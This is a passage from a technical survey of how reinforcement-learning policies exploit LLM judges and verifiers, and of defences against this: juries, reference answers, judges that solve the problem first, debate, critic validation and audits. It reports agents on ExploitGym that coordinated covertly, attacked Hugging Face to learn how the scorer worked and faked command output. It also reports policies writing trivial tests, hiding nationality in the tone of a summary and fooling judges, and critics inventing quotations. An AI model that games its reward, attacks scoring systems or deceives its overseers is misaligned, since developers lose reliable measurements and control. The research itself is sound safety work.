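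This is probably because a weak test suite accepts particular wrong programs for one problem, and these are useless for the next. Li and colleagues likewise found that errors confined to single questions tend not to spread. Larger models or longer training might still lead to a trick that works on every problem. Zhang also measured only correctness, not whether the errors became harder for people to spot, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment with two easy tests.

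*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a check that has the same flaw on every question. The model receives descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train the model was shown, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

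The researchers detected this by renaming all the trains and cars and running the model's answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails. Some of the lists were written to look like rules. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, used the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. The larger GPT-5 used it on 4 of all 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 mini never used it at its lowest reasoning effort, but did so more than 80 times at its highest. None of the eight models without RLVR used it, although the researchers had to assume how OpenAI had trained its models.

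A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that the check caused the behavior. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one with the original check as the reward and one with the renaming check. In the first copy, the reward kept rising after about step 250, but the score under the renaming check stopped improving. By step 500 the two scores were 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. A better checking program fixed the problem without a judge or new labels.

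### A judge among seven faulty checks

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with other imperfect checks on a task whose true score can be computed exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and the model being trained has to explain the decision by naming the features that mattered. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work out which features mattered.

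Apart from small penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, the true score is

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the named features that mattered, and R is the share of the necessary features that the explanation names. If three features determine the decision and the explanation names these three plus five others, then P is 3/8, R is 1 and the score is 0.55.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each check. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

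| Check used as the reward | Its fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | One rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | May misread which features the explanation names | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random noise, 5% | Misreads 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random noise, 15% | Misreads 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
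| Random noise, 30% | Misreads 30% of features | 0.641 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Doesn't penalize extra features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Accepts any set of features that settles the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The policies exploited the recall and sufficiency checks by naming ever more features, since neither check penalized irrelevant ones. The check of the decision alone was accurate, but the policy already stated the right decision nearly every time. In 137 of the 150 steps, all outputs in a group therefore earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing. An accurate outcome check can thus be useless for teaching a quality it doesn't measure.

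The judge, a Claude Haiku model, did no measurable harm, but its task was easy. It only had to identify which features an explanation named, and a program then scored them against the exact answer. This setup is much closer to a reference-based judge than to one that decides on its own whether an explanation is right. The result also comes from a single run. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the study with different software and a second model, the sufficiency check again did harm, but usually less than half as much.

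### An attack on a scoring system

Policies in these experiments came across flaws while learning a task, but capable agents can also investigate how their work is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages on an improvised board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

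Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had not realized were impossible. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task, which was enough to defeat the outcome check. But their written reasoning shows that they also expected a model to read the records of their work and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They developed tools for faking the results of their own commands, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contain such fakes, all apparently small tests.

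OpenAI had not set up a judge model to read the records, so the case is not evidence of whether a judge would have caught the agents or been fooled by them. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behavior. But the incident does show that agents under pressure to pass an impossible test may attack the scoring system. Developers who use outcome checks therefore need to protect the files and programs behind them, however good the tests are.

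### What a judge can recognize

The best-supported advantage of judges is that they recognize correct answers in unexpected forms. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that runs a rule-based checker first and sends only the answers it rejects to a judge with 1.5 billion parameters. This improved the trained model by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. A similar combination improved the model by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Another model-based checker was far more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, but using it in training improved the model by only 0.8 points.

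Running the rules first saves computing but does little to protect the judge from manipulation. The judge reviews the answers the rules reject, and these include nearly all the wrong ones. A policy that learns to fool the judge can therefore earn the same reward as it would without the rules. The false-positive rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter judge was not reported.

Judges can also consider what the user wanted, which tests capture only in part. Kenton and colleagues add that a judge can weigh conflicting aims and that developers don't have to program a new reward for every task. In Rajan's audit, 169 of the 873 patches behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the issue. The model reviewer classified 60 of these as wrong, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did, but a program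 that checked for identical behavior would have rejected it.

These verdicts were uncertain, since a second model agreed on whether a patch was wrong for only 79% of the patches. Rajan also asked a judge whether newly written tests would block particular wrong patches, then ran the tests to check. The judge said yes in 61 cases that the runs could settle, and it was wrong in 30 of them. Rajan advises running the code wherever that can decide the question. It is plausible that training with a judge makes code easier to maintain, but neither Rajan nor Kenton and colleagues measured this.

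A third possible advantage of judges is better generalization. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the gap between training and held-out reward was smaller with the judge than with the answer key, and this difference was larger with smaller data sets. Perhaps a policy trained with an answer key can memorize the answers to its training questions, while a judge rewards habits that carry over to other questions.

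Tricks that fool the judge also carry over, but they may not fully explain the small gap. The gap was also small in the debate runs, where one policy learned both to write answers and to criticize them, even though that policy exploited the judge much less. Kenton and colleagues say they don't understand the result, and the policy trained with the answer key still solved more held-out problems.

### Approving steps without waiting for the outcome

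It may also be worth withholding some outcomes from training even when they are available, because an agent that learns from final results may discover a plan that earns a high reward in a way nobody intended or understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking if the plan needs at least two steps that would not earn the reward separately. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, changes what the agent can learn from at each step.

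Let aᵢ be the agent's action in situation sᵢ. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximize

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σⱼ γ^(j−i) r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], summed over all later steps j

where r is the reward, E is the expected value and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA drops the sum and maximizes

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but training reinforces a step only if it pays off immediately or the overseer expects it to be useful.

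In the main programming experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to solve it. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage, and the program's reward was the share of those tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a high reward for the program also reinforced the tests that came before it. Gemini learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same expected output, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem.

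With MONA, the reward for the program no longer affected the training of the test-writing step. The measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on high-quality tests that neither policy had trained on. Both conditions used the same reward functions and had ten runs each. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the experiment is better evidence about the incentive than about how often normal training would produce this behavior.

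The method works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. In a second task, the policy summarized loan applications and was not supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality. When the researchers replaced the overseer's approval with the outcome after a fixed model finished the task, the policy learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

MONA can make an agent less capable, because the agent won't learn an excellent strategy if the overseer cannot see its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first and turned out to be brilliant. They consider monitoring sufficient for current systems and do not recommend MONA for them. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the policy could still write a program that simply returned the expected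 answer to each test.

This supports approving each step with foresight, but not using a judge that sees only finished results. Ordinary training uses that judge's verdict to reinforce every step that led to the result, so the policy can still learn to use early steps to set up a result that will impress the judge. MONA removes that incentive, but it requires far more of the overseer, who has to predict the consequences of each step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that making these predictions could justify prediction markets or entire research projects. A policy under MONA still gains by making a single step look better than it is, so a weak judge in the overseer's place would remain open to manipulation.

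## Making a judge harder to fool

Developers can try to make a judge harder to fool by choosing a stronger model, combining several judges, giving the judge a reference answer, having it solve the problem itself, or training a second model to point out faults. Most of these methods improve verdicts on a fixed set of answers, but in training they also have to keep working as the model being trained adapts to them.

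In experiments by Wang, Mahmoud and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, policies exploited stronger judges (larger ones or ones that reason) later or less deeply, but still exploited many of them. Reasoning alone helped little. When Liu and colleagues used an ordinary Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, its scores for the policies rose quickly, but the policies showed only limited improvement on the gold standard.

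### Juries and shared errors

A jury of several judges works well if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept half of all wrong answers, and an answer earns reward only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, the jury accepts one wrong answer in eight.

Zhou argues that the errors are not independent. Judges without a reference answer all respond to how plausible an answer looks, so they tend to accept the same wrong ones. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the probability that judge i accepts it. If every qᵢ rises with s and the judges have nothing else in common, the jury's false-positive rate is

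E[q₁(s) · q₂(s) · … · q_N(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] · E[q₂(s)] · … · E[q_N(s)]

The right-hand side is the rate that independent errors would give. Suppose two judges each accept 90% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of clumsy ones, and half of the wrong answers are of each kind. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 25% of wrong answers, but they both accept 41% (the average of 0.9² and 0.1²). If training makes all the wrong answers plausible, this rises to 81%. Majority votes have the same weakness, as does any other rule under which an extra vote in favour never turns acceptance into rejection.

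Zhou tested this on the Qwen3-4B policy that had trained on GSM8K using its own verdicts. The table shows how many of the policy's wrong answers each judge accepted. The last row is the product of the three judges' rates.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |
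| The same, if errors were independent | 23.9% | 47.2% |

These figures come from the run in which the jury did best. Over three runs, the jury accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training. The overlap between the judges' errors explains only part of this. The wrong answers had also become more convincing to each judge, so the jury would have accepted 47% of them even if the judges' errors had been independent.

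When the jury supplied the training reward, the policy learned to fool all three judges at once, while its accuracy did not change. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a larger judge outside the jury, rose from 56% to 85%.

A jury is more useful against errors that no policy has been trained to produce. Zhou also had three judges assess programs from an untrained model. The best single judge accepted 26% of the wrong programs, and the three together accepted 16%. That is still 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent.

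Judges can also wrongly reject the same answers. Yue and Vance compared four judges from different developers on factual questions. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges, set to be as strict as the strictest single judges, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training on this vote, the Qwen policy refused to give 85% of the former capitals it knew, and the Llama policy refused to give 95%. With single judges of the same strictness, the rates were 53% to 82% for Qwen and 89% to 98% for Llama, so the vote offered no protection.

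### When a jury did improve training

A study from October 2026 found a benefit from combining judges, though not from simple averaging. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the medical and scientific rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues' study. Each judge rated a response from 1 to 5. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, used the probabilities that the judge assigned to the five ratings to calculate its expected rating and a weight

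c = 1 / (1 + variance)

A judge that puts all its probability on one rating gets a weight of 1, while one that splits its probability equally between 2 and 5 has a variance of 2.25 and gets a weight of 0.31. The reward is the weighted average of the judges' expected ratings. If two judges' ratings differ by more than a set amount (1.2 points in the medical runs), the software replaces the response's reward with the group's mean, so the response has no effect on the update.

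| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% |
| Best single judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, plain average | 30.7% |
| The same pair, without disagreements | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| The same pair, weighted and without disagreements | 36.4% |

Averaging the two judges' scores gave a result between the 29.6% and 33.8% they achieved when used alone. Leaving out cases where the judges disagreed made a larger difference than averaging. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the evaluator, but GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from another model family, also ranked the best combination first.

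The 2.5-point gain over the best single judge is uncertain. Liu, Harrington and colleagues chose the disagreement threshold using 1,000 prompts that were also part of the final test. On those prompts, a slightly higher threshold, which left out 2% of responses instead of 5%, lowered the score by 5.7 points. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the best combination scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant over five runs.

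These results are compatible with Zhou's. Leaving out responses on which the judges disagree removes errors that only one judge makes, but if both judges accept the same wrong claim, the policy still gets its reward. The filter can also discard a response in which only one judge noticed a real danger. Each additional judge also requires another verdict per output.

The same study also tested a simpler measure, a length penalty in the reward, to counter the known bias of judges toward longer responses. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge and no penalty, responses grew to an average of 3,869 characters. The penalty reduced this to 1,815, and the score on the 1,000 prompts rose slightly, from 29.6% to 31.4%.

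### References written by a stronger model

A reference answer gives a judge new information, which adding more judges does not. When Yue and Vance showed the reference answer to their Qwen3.5-9B judge, training with that judge stopped causing refusals of former capitals and kept the whole gain from outcome training. Open-ended requests have no single correct answer, but a stronger model can write a good example for the judge to compare responses with.

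In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models reference answers from GPT-4o and asked them which of two responses was better. With standard instructions and no reference, the judges agreed with human choices 72.3% to 73.7% of the time, averaged over five datasets. Adding only the reference to the prompt raised agreement to about 74% or 75%. Agreement reached 79.1% when the prompt also told the judges how to use the reference, for example to check facts against it and mark down material that goes beyond it. Weaker judges benefited most. Llama-3-8B improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Qwen2.5-72B improved from 79.4% to 84.6%.

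The researchers then used such judgments in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 prompts for about $40 in total. Two models first learned to imitate these references. Each model then wrote five responses per prompt, judged all ten possible pairs itself, and trained to prefer its best response over its worst. The table shows the results on two benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model compares responses with ones written by GPT-4.

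| Model and benchmark | After imitation only | Judge without references | Judge with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | 53.9 | 67.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 42.2 | 53.8 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 48.8 | 65.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 56.5 | 71.8 | 74.1 |

References from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, still helped. With them, the Llama model scored 1.8 points higher on AlpacaEval and 16.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than with a judge that had no references.

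The experiment hardly tested whether a policy can learn to fool such a judge. The judge compared all the responses before this stage of training began, so the policy could not earn reward for a trick and then use it more often. The final scores also came from judges, which may prefer responses in the style of the references for reasons other than quality. Even with a correct reference, judges can be easy to fool, as Zhao and colleagues showed with answers that contained only a stock phrase.

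The approach is cheap as long as a stronger model exists to write the references. A developer training the most capable model of its kind would need to use experts or finished human work instead.

### Having the judge answer first

A judge can also produce its own reference answer, which worked much better in Zhou's tests than telling it to check the work. On 128 of the GSM8K questions, the Qwen3-4B judge accepted 89% of the trained policy's wrong answers. It still accepted 72% when Zhou instructed it to recompute the solution independently and reject the answer if unsure. When it had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. The same method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate to 3.5%.

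The judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own exactly, which limits how often it can be wrong. Let t be the correct answer, a the policy's answer and S the judge's. If a is wrong and the judge accepts it, then S = a, so S must be wrong as well. Therefore

P(accept | a is wrong) = P(S = a) ≤ P(S ≠ t) = 1 − solve accuracy

Solve accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. A developer can measure it by having the judge solve these problems without seeing the policy's answers, provided that seeing them wouldn't influence the judge's own answers. Suppose the policy answers 18 when asked how many divisors 360 has. A judge that correctly finds 24 rejects this answer, and so does a judge that mistakenly finds 20. The wrong answer earns reward only if the judge also gets 18.

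Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate when judging independently could be at most 7%. The actual rate was lower because its mistakes seldom matched the policy's. A rate above this bound shows that a judge is not working independently. When Qwen3-4B was instructed to recompute the answer, its false-positive rate was 72%, about ten times the bound, so the policy's answer must have influenced its solution.

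For the training reward, Zhou used a stricter version in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Three more runs with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy also showed no exploitation. But the Qwen policy's accuracy barely changed, whereas training with the answer key had raised it by about 3 points.

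The test also favoured the judge. Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning, so the policy solved only about 20% of the problems, while the judge could solve them 93% of the time. A judge loses this advantage when the policy becomes better than it at solving the problems. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used could solve 66.7% of their problems. At that accuracy the bound is 33%, and it is probably higher on the problems the policy gets wrong, which tend to be harder. The judge would also reject correct answers to problems it cannot solve, so the policy would get no reward for solving them.

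Writing its own solution first can make a weak judge less reliable. In another test, Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each problem and measured the gap between the share of chosen programs the judge passed and the smaller share that passed the real tests. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, the gap shrank from 38 to 23 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

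The improvement was smaller for programs partly because two correct programs can look different, so the judge can't just check whether they match. The bound holds only for answers short enough to compare exactly. With an essay or a treatment plan, the judge has to decide whether two different texts are equally good, and the policy's text can influence that decision. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that having judges write their own reference first raised agreement with people only from 72.3% to 73.3% on open-ended requests.

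Solving a problem takes more computation than giving a quick verdict. In the Gemma experiments, Zhou allowed the solving judge up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge 256. But if the judge writes its solution without seeing the policy's answer, a developer could reuse that solution as an answer key for every output to the same question.

### Debate

Debate doesn't require the judge to solve the problem alone. A second player, the critic, looks for errors and presents them to the judge. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one model learned both roles. As "Alice" it wrote a solution, and as "Bob" it wrote a critique of at most 50 to 150 words. The judge read both before voting on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If r is the share of votes for Alice, the rewards are

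Alice: r, Bob: 1 − r

Bob earns reward by exposing errors, so Alice should find it harder to earn reward with a persuasive wrong answer. After training, the developer uses only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. Bob is therefore allowed to exaggerate or even lie, as long as Alice learns to give better answers.

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for the answer key. Debate thus recovered

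(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the difference between the judge and the key. If the policy started at 66.7%, debate kept 76% of the gain from outcome training at its peak, up from 56% with the judge alone. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling as training continued. For a developer without an answer key, this may matter more than the two extra points, because stopping at the right step becomes less important. The debate figure combines four runs with slightly different settings.

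The critic had to learn along with the policy, since preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone. Two simpler ideas also failed. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it judged them one at a time. Requiring the policy to write its solution in short numbered steps made accuracy peak lower and then fall faster.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. A single critique protected this weaker judge less well, but adding a reply from Alice raised its accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. The extra round did not help the normal judge.

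### The critic can fool the judge too

Bob's reward also depends on the judge's approval, so Bob can game that approval. Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues write that accuracy then collapsed. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Against the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. The reward for winning produced the same behaviour whether the instructions asked Bob to confirm correct solutions or always to argue against them.

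A word limit contains the problem but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. The judge is also a bottleneck. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Bob using the answer key. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the correct verdict.

The dependence on details may explain a contrasting result. Wells and colleagues, whose 2026 study Kenton and colleagues discuss, also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their policy became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won by raising false objections. Their Qwen3 model could solve most of the problems before training, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues attribute the different result to this artificial limit and note that their own problems were harder and their models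 more capable. Nobody has tested that explanation by changing one factor at a time. Both groups agree that debate can improve answers and that a critic will learn to fool the judge if it can, but they disagree on whether the harm from fooling the judge outweighs the protection the critic provides.

Earlier work suggests when debate helps. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after debaters had trained against each other. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent had no such benefit. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate without training in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and abstract puzzles. Debate improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of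 debater and judge, and had no effect in the other two. It helped only if the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

An updated post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds that the judge needs a minimum level of ability. An earlier version reported that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. That finding matches what Kenton and colleagues saw with their normal judge, but not with their weakened one.

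Debate makes training slower and more complicated. Only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, and Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable, so accuracy took more steps to peak. Using separate models for the two roles would avoid interference between them but double the memory required. All of this evidence on training against a weaker judge comes from mathematics, and in open-ended tasks a judge may be worse at distinguishing sound objections from merely persuasive ones.

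### Checking the critic's objections

A critic has less reason to bluff if something other than a judge decides whether its objections are true. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, use this idea for texts and programs that must meet many requirements. Let R(c) be 1 if an output meets requirement c and 0 otherwise. The output is correct only if

min R(c) = 1, taken over all requirements c

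so one violated requirement is enough to reject it. The critic's task is to find that requirement. For a biography, it names one claim that is probably false, and an external validator compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the writer 0. If it is true, the writer gets 1 and the critic 0. The critic therefore earns nothing for a false accusation, however well it argues.

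Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write eight-sentence biographies and measured the share of correct facts.

| Training method | Correct facts | Calls to the validator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 72.3% | – |
| Validator checks every fact | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Validator checks the critic's choices | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic reduced the number of checks by a factor of 5.7, and by a factor of 4.4 for four-sentence biographies. The reduction grows with length because longer biographies contain more facts, but the critic still lists only a few.

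For programs, the critic proposes a test that the code might fail. Two versions of a Qwen coding model averaged 53.2 and 56.6 after training with the critic on 2,000 problems, slightly above the 52.3 and 55.9 they averaged after ordinary training with test suites on about 22,000 problems. Training with the critic needed 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million, though running a test takes little compute anyway.

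The method depends on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, 60.7% of the facts a 4-billion-parameter model gave after training were correct, slightly below the 61.9% before training. The method can therefore enforce only requirements that someone or something can check. It would catch a false date in a biography, but not a dull style, unless a judge decided what counts as dull.

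### Retraining the evaluator

Wu and colleagues also tested a frozen critic, which stops learning while the policy trains. With it, 82.5% of the 4-billion-parameter model's facts were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% with a critic that kept training. But the model reached this figure by writing less. It produced 17.8 correct and 3.8 incorrect facts per biography, compared with 21.6 and 4.8 with the retrained critic. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within a few rounds, because the policy had learned to avoid the tests the critic proposed. With the retrained critic, the share stayed above 39%.

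A developer can retrain a judge in a similar way. The developer collects outputs that the judge scores highly, finds out which are wrong, adds those to the judge's training data with the correct labels, and continues training the policy against the retrained judge. The frozen-critic result suggests why this could help, but the evidence is indirect because that critic proposed faults for an external check and did not assign the reward itself.

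Retraining works best against errors that are easy to describe. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to resist the empty answers and stock phrases they had discovered. Zhou points out that this training doesn't address fluent solutions with a wrong step, which look much like correct ones. Blocking one flaw may help only briefly, since the policy in Lyu and colleagues' experiments soon began exploiting another. Li and colleagues' results suggest first repairing the errors that affect many questions.

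Some of a judge's errors are visible before training starts. Yue and Vance recommend having the judge score answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, then counting the rejections for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most answers of one kind, the policy will probably stop giving them. Wrong answers that the judge accepts are harder to find in advance, because the policy may not write them yet.

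Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training will expose flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. They expect debate to scale better than repeatedly updating the judge because the critic improves together with the policy. Retraining the judge also requires someone else to recognize its new errors, since the judge accepted the wrong outputs and so cannot supply the corrected labels.

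## How many real outcome checks must be kept

Developers who use a judge to reduce the number of real outcome checks still need some of those checks to retrain the judge or to stop training the policy at the right step. How many they need depends on the purpose. Measuring how far the judge's score has drifted from the truth takes the same number of checks whether the policy produces ten thousand outputs or ten million. Correcting the training reward requires checking a share of the questions or steps, so the number of checks grows with the length of the run.

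### Measuring the drift

A developer can run the real check on a small random sample of outputs (an audit) and use the result to correct the judge's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for sciences such as proteomics and astronomy, where machine-learning predictions can cost far less than real measurements.

Let fᵢ be the judge's score for output i and yᵢ the true score, each 0 or 1. If the judge alone scores N outputs and the developer audits n others, the estimated true score is

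θ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

The first term is the judge's average. The second is the average difference between truth and judge in the audit, and adding it removes the judge's bias, whatever its cause. The 95% confidence interval is

θ ± 1.96 √(σ_d²/n + σ_f²/N)

where σ_d² is the variance of the differences in the audit and σ_f² is the variance of the judge's scores. N is usually so large that only the first fraction matters.

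In Zhou's main experiment, the judge passed 94% of the trained policy's answers, but only 20% were correct. Suppose that the judge scores 20,000 such answers, a developer checks the real outcomes of another 200, and the judge never rejects a correct answer. The judge then wrongly accepts about 148 of the 200, or 74%, and subtracting this from its 94% pass rate gives an estimate of 20%. The differences between the judge's verdicts and the real outcomes have a variance of 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19, so the margin of error is about 6 points on either side. The true score could be anywhere from 14% to 26%, which is far below 94%, so 200 checks are plenty to show that this judge's pass rate is much too high.

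A small gap takes more work because the margin has to be smaller than the gap. If the judge's average is 2 points too high, a margin of 2 points requires

n = 1.96² · σ_d² / 0.02²

The variance depends on how often the judge and the check disagree, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average but still add noise.

| Judge's errors | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| Wrongly accepts 2% of outputs | About 190 |
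| Wrongly accepts 6% and wrongly rejects 4% | About 960 |
| Wrongly accepts 11% and wrongly rejects 9% | About 1,900 |

Even these numbers are too low. With a margin of error equal to the gap, an audit misses the gap about half the time, and raising the chance of finding it to 80% takes twice as many checks. The 190 checks in the top row would also include only about four errors, too few for the formula to be reliable. A developer who wants to stop training when performance peaks will need one of the larger audits, because a decline starts with a loss of only a point or two.

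An audit's results apply only to the policy that produced the outputs, so a developer has to repeat the audit as training continues. Twelve audits of 200 outputs each take 2,400 checks, or 0.2% of the roughly 1.2 million outputs in the training run by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale.

The judge must not have been trained on the audited outputs. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the method remains valid when predictions are poor, although they don't narrow the confidence interval, but it requires predictions that are independent of the audited data. So a developer who retrains a judge on audited outputs needs new audits to measure the retrained judge.

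An accurate average can still hide a serious loss on one kind of question. In Yue and Vance's experiments, 17 of 750 training questions asked for the capitals of former states. A random audit of 200 questions would include about four or five of these, hardly enough to notice that a policy has stopped answering them.

### How many labels a judge can save

In the example with the 94% pass rate, adding the judge's 20,000 verdicts to the 200 true scores widened the margin from 5.5 points to 6.1. This judge accepts nearly everything, so its verdicts carry little information and its errors add noise. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solved this problem by weighting the judge's scores according to how informative they are. The resulting estimate is essentially never worse than one based on the true scores alone.

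Even the best weight can't save many labels if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, considered yes-or-no verdicts and random audits. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. They proved that no unbiased method can make n true labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels. A judge can therefore replace at most a share ρ² of the labels that a given precision requires. For the judge with the 94% pass rate, ρ² is at most 0.016, so it replaces about 3 labels in 200.

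Their main result is that ρ² is at most one half when a judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct. Such a judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives.

A judge with constant error rates saves fewer true labels as the policy improves. Suppose a policy is correct 90% of the time, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of both its right and its wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge rejects 90 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so only half of its rejections are right. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, ρ², is 0.39, and a developer who would have needed 1,000 true labels without the judge still needs 610. If the policy were correct only half the time, the same judge would save 64% of the labels.

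Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, judges cut the number of real checks needed by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped slightly.

Larger savings are possible if judging is much easier than the task. If the judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the evaluated model, each true label can be worth up to 10 labels instead of 2, a saving of up to 90%. A high agreement rate alone doesn't guarantee any saving. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can agree with the truth at any rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100% and still save no labels.

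### Putting true outcomes into the reward

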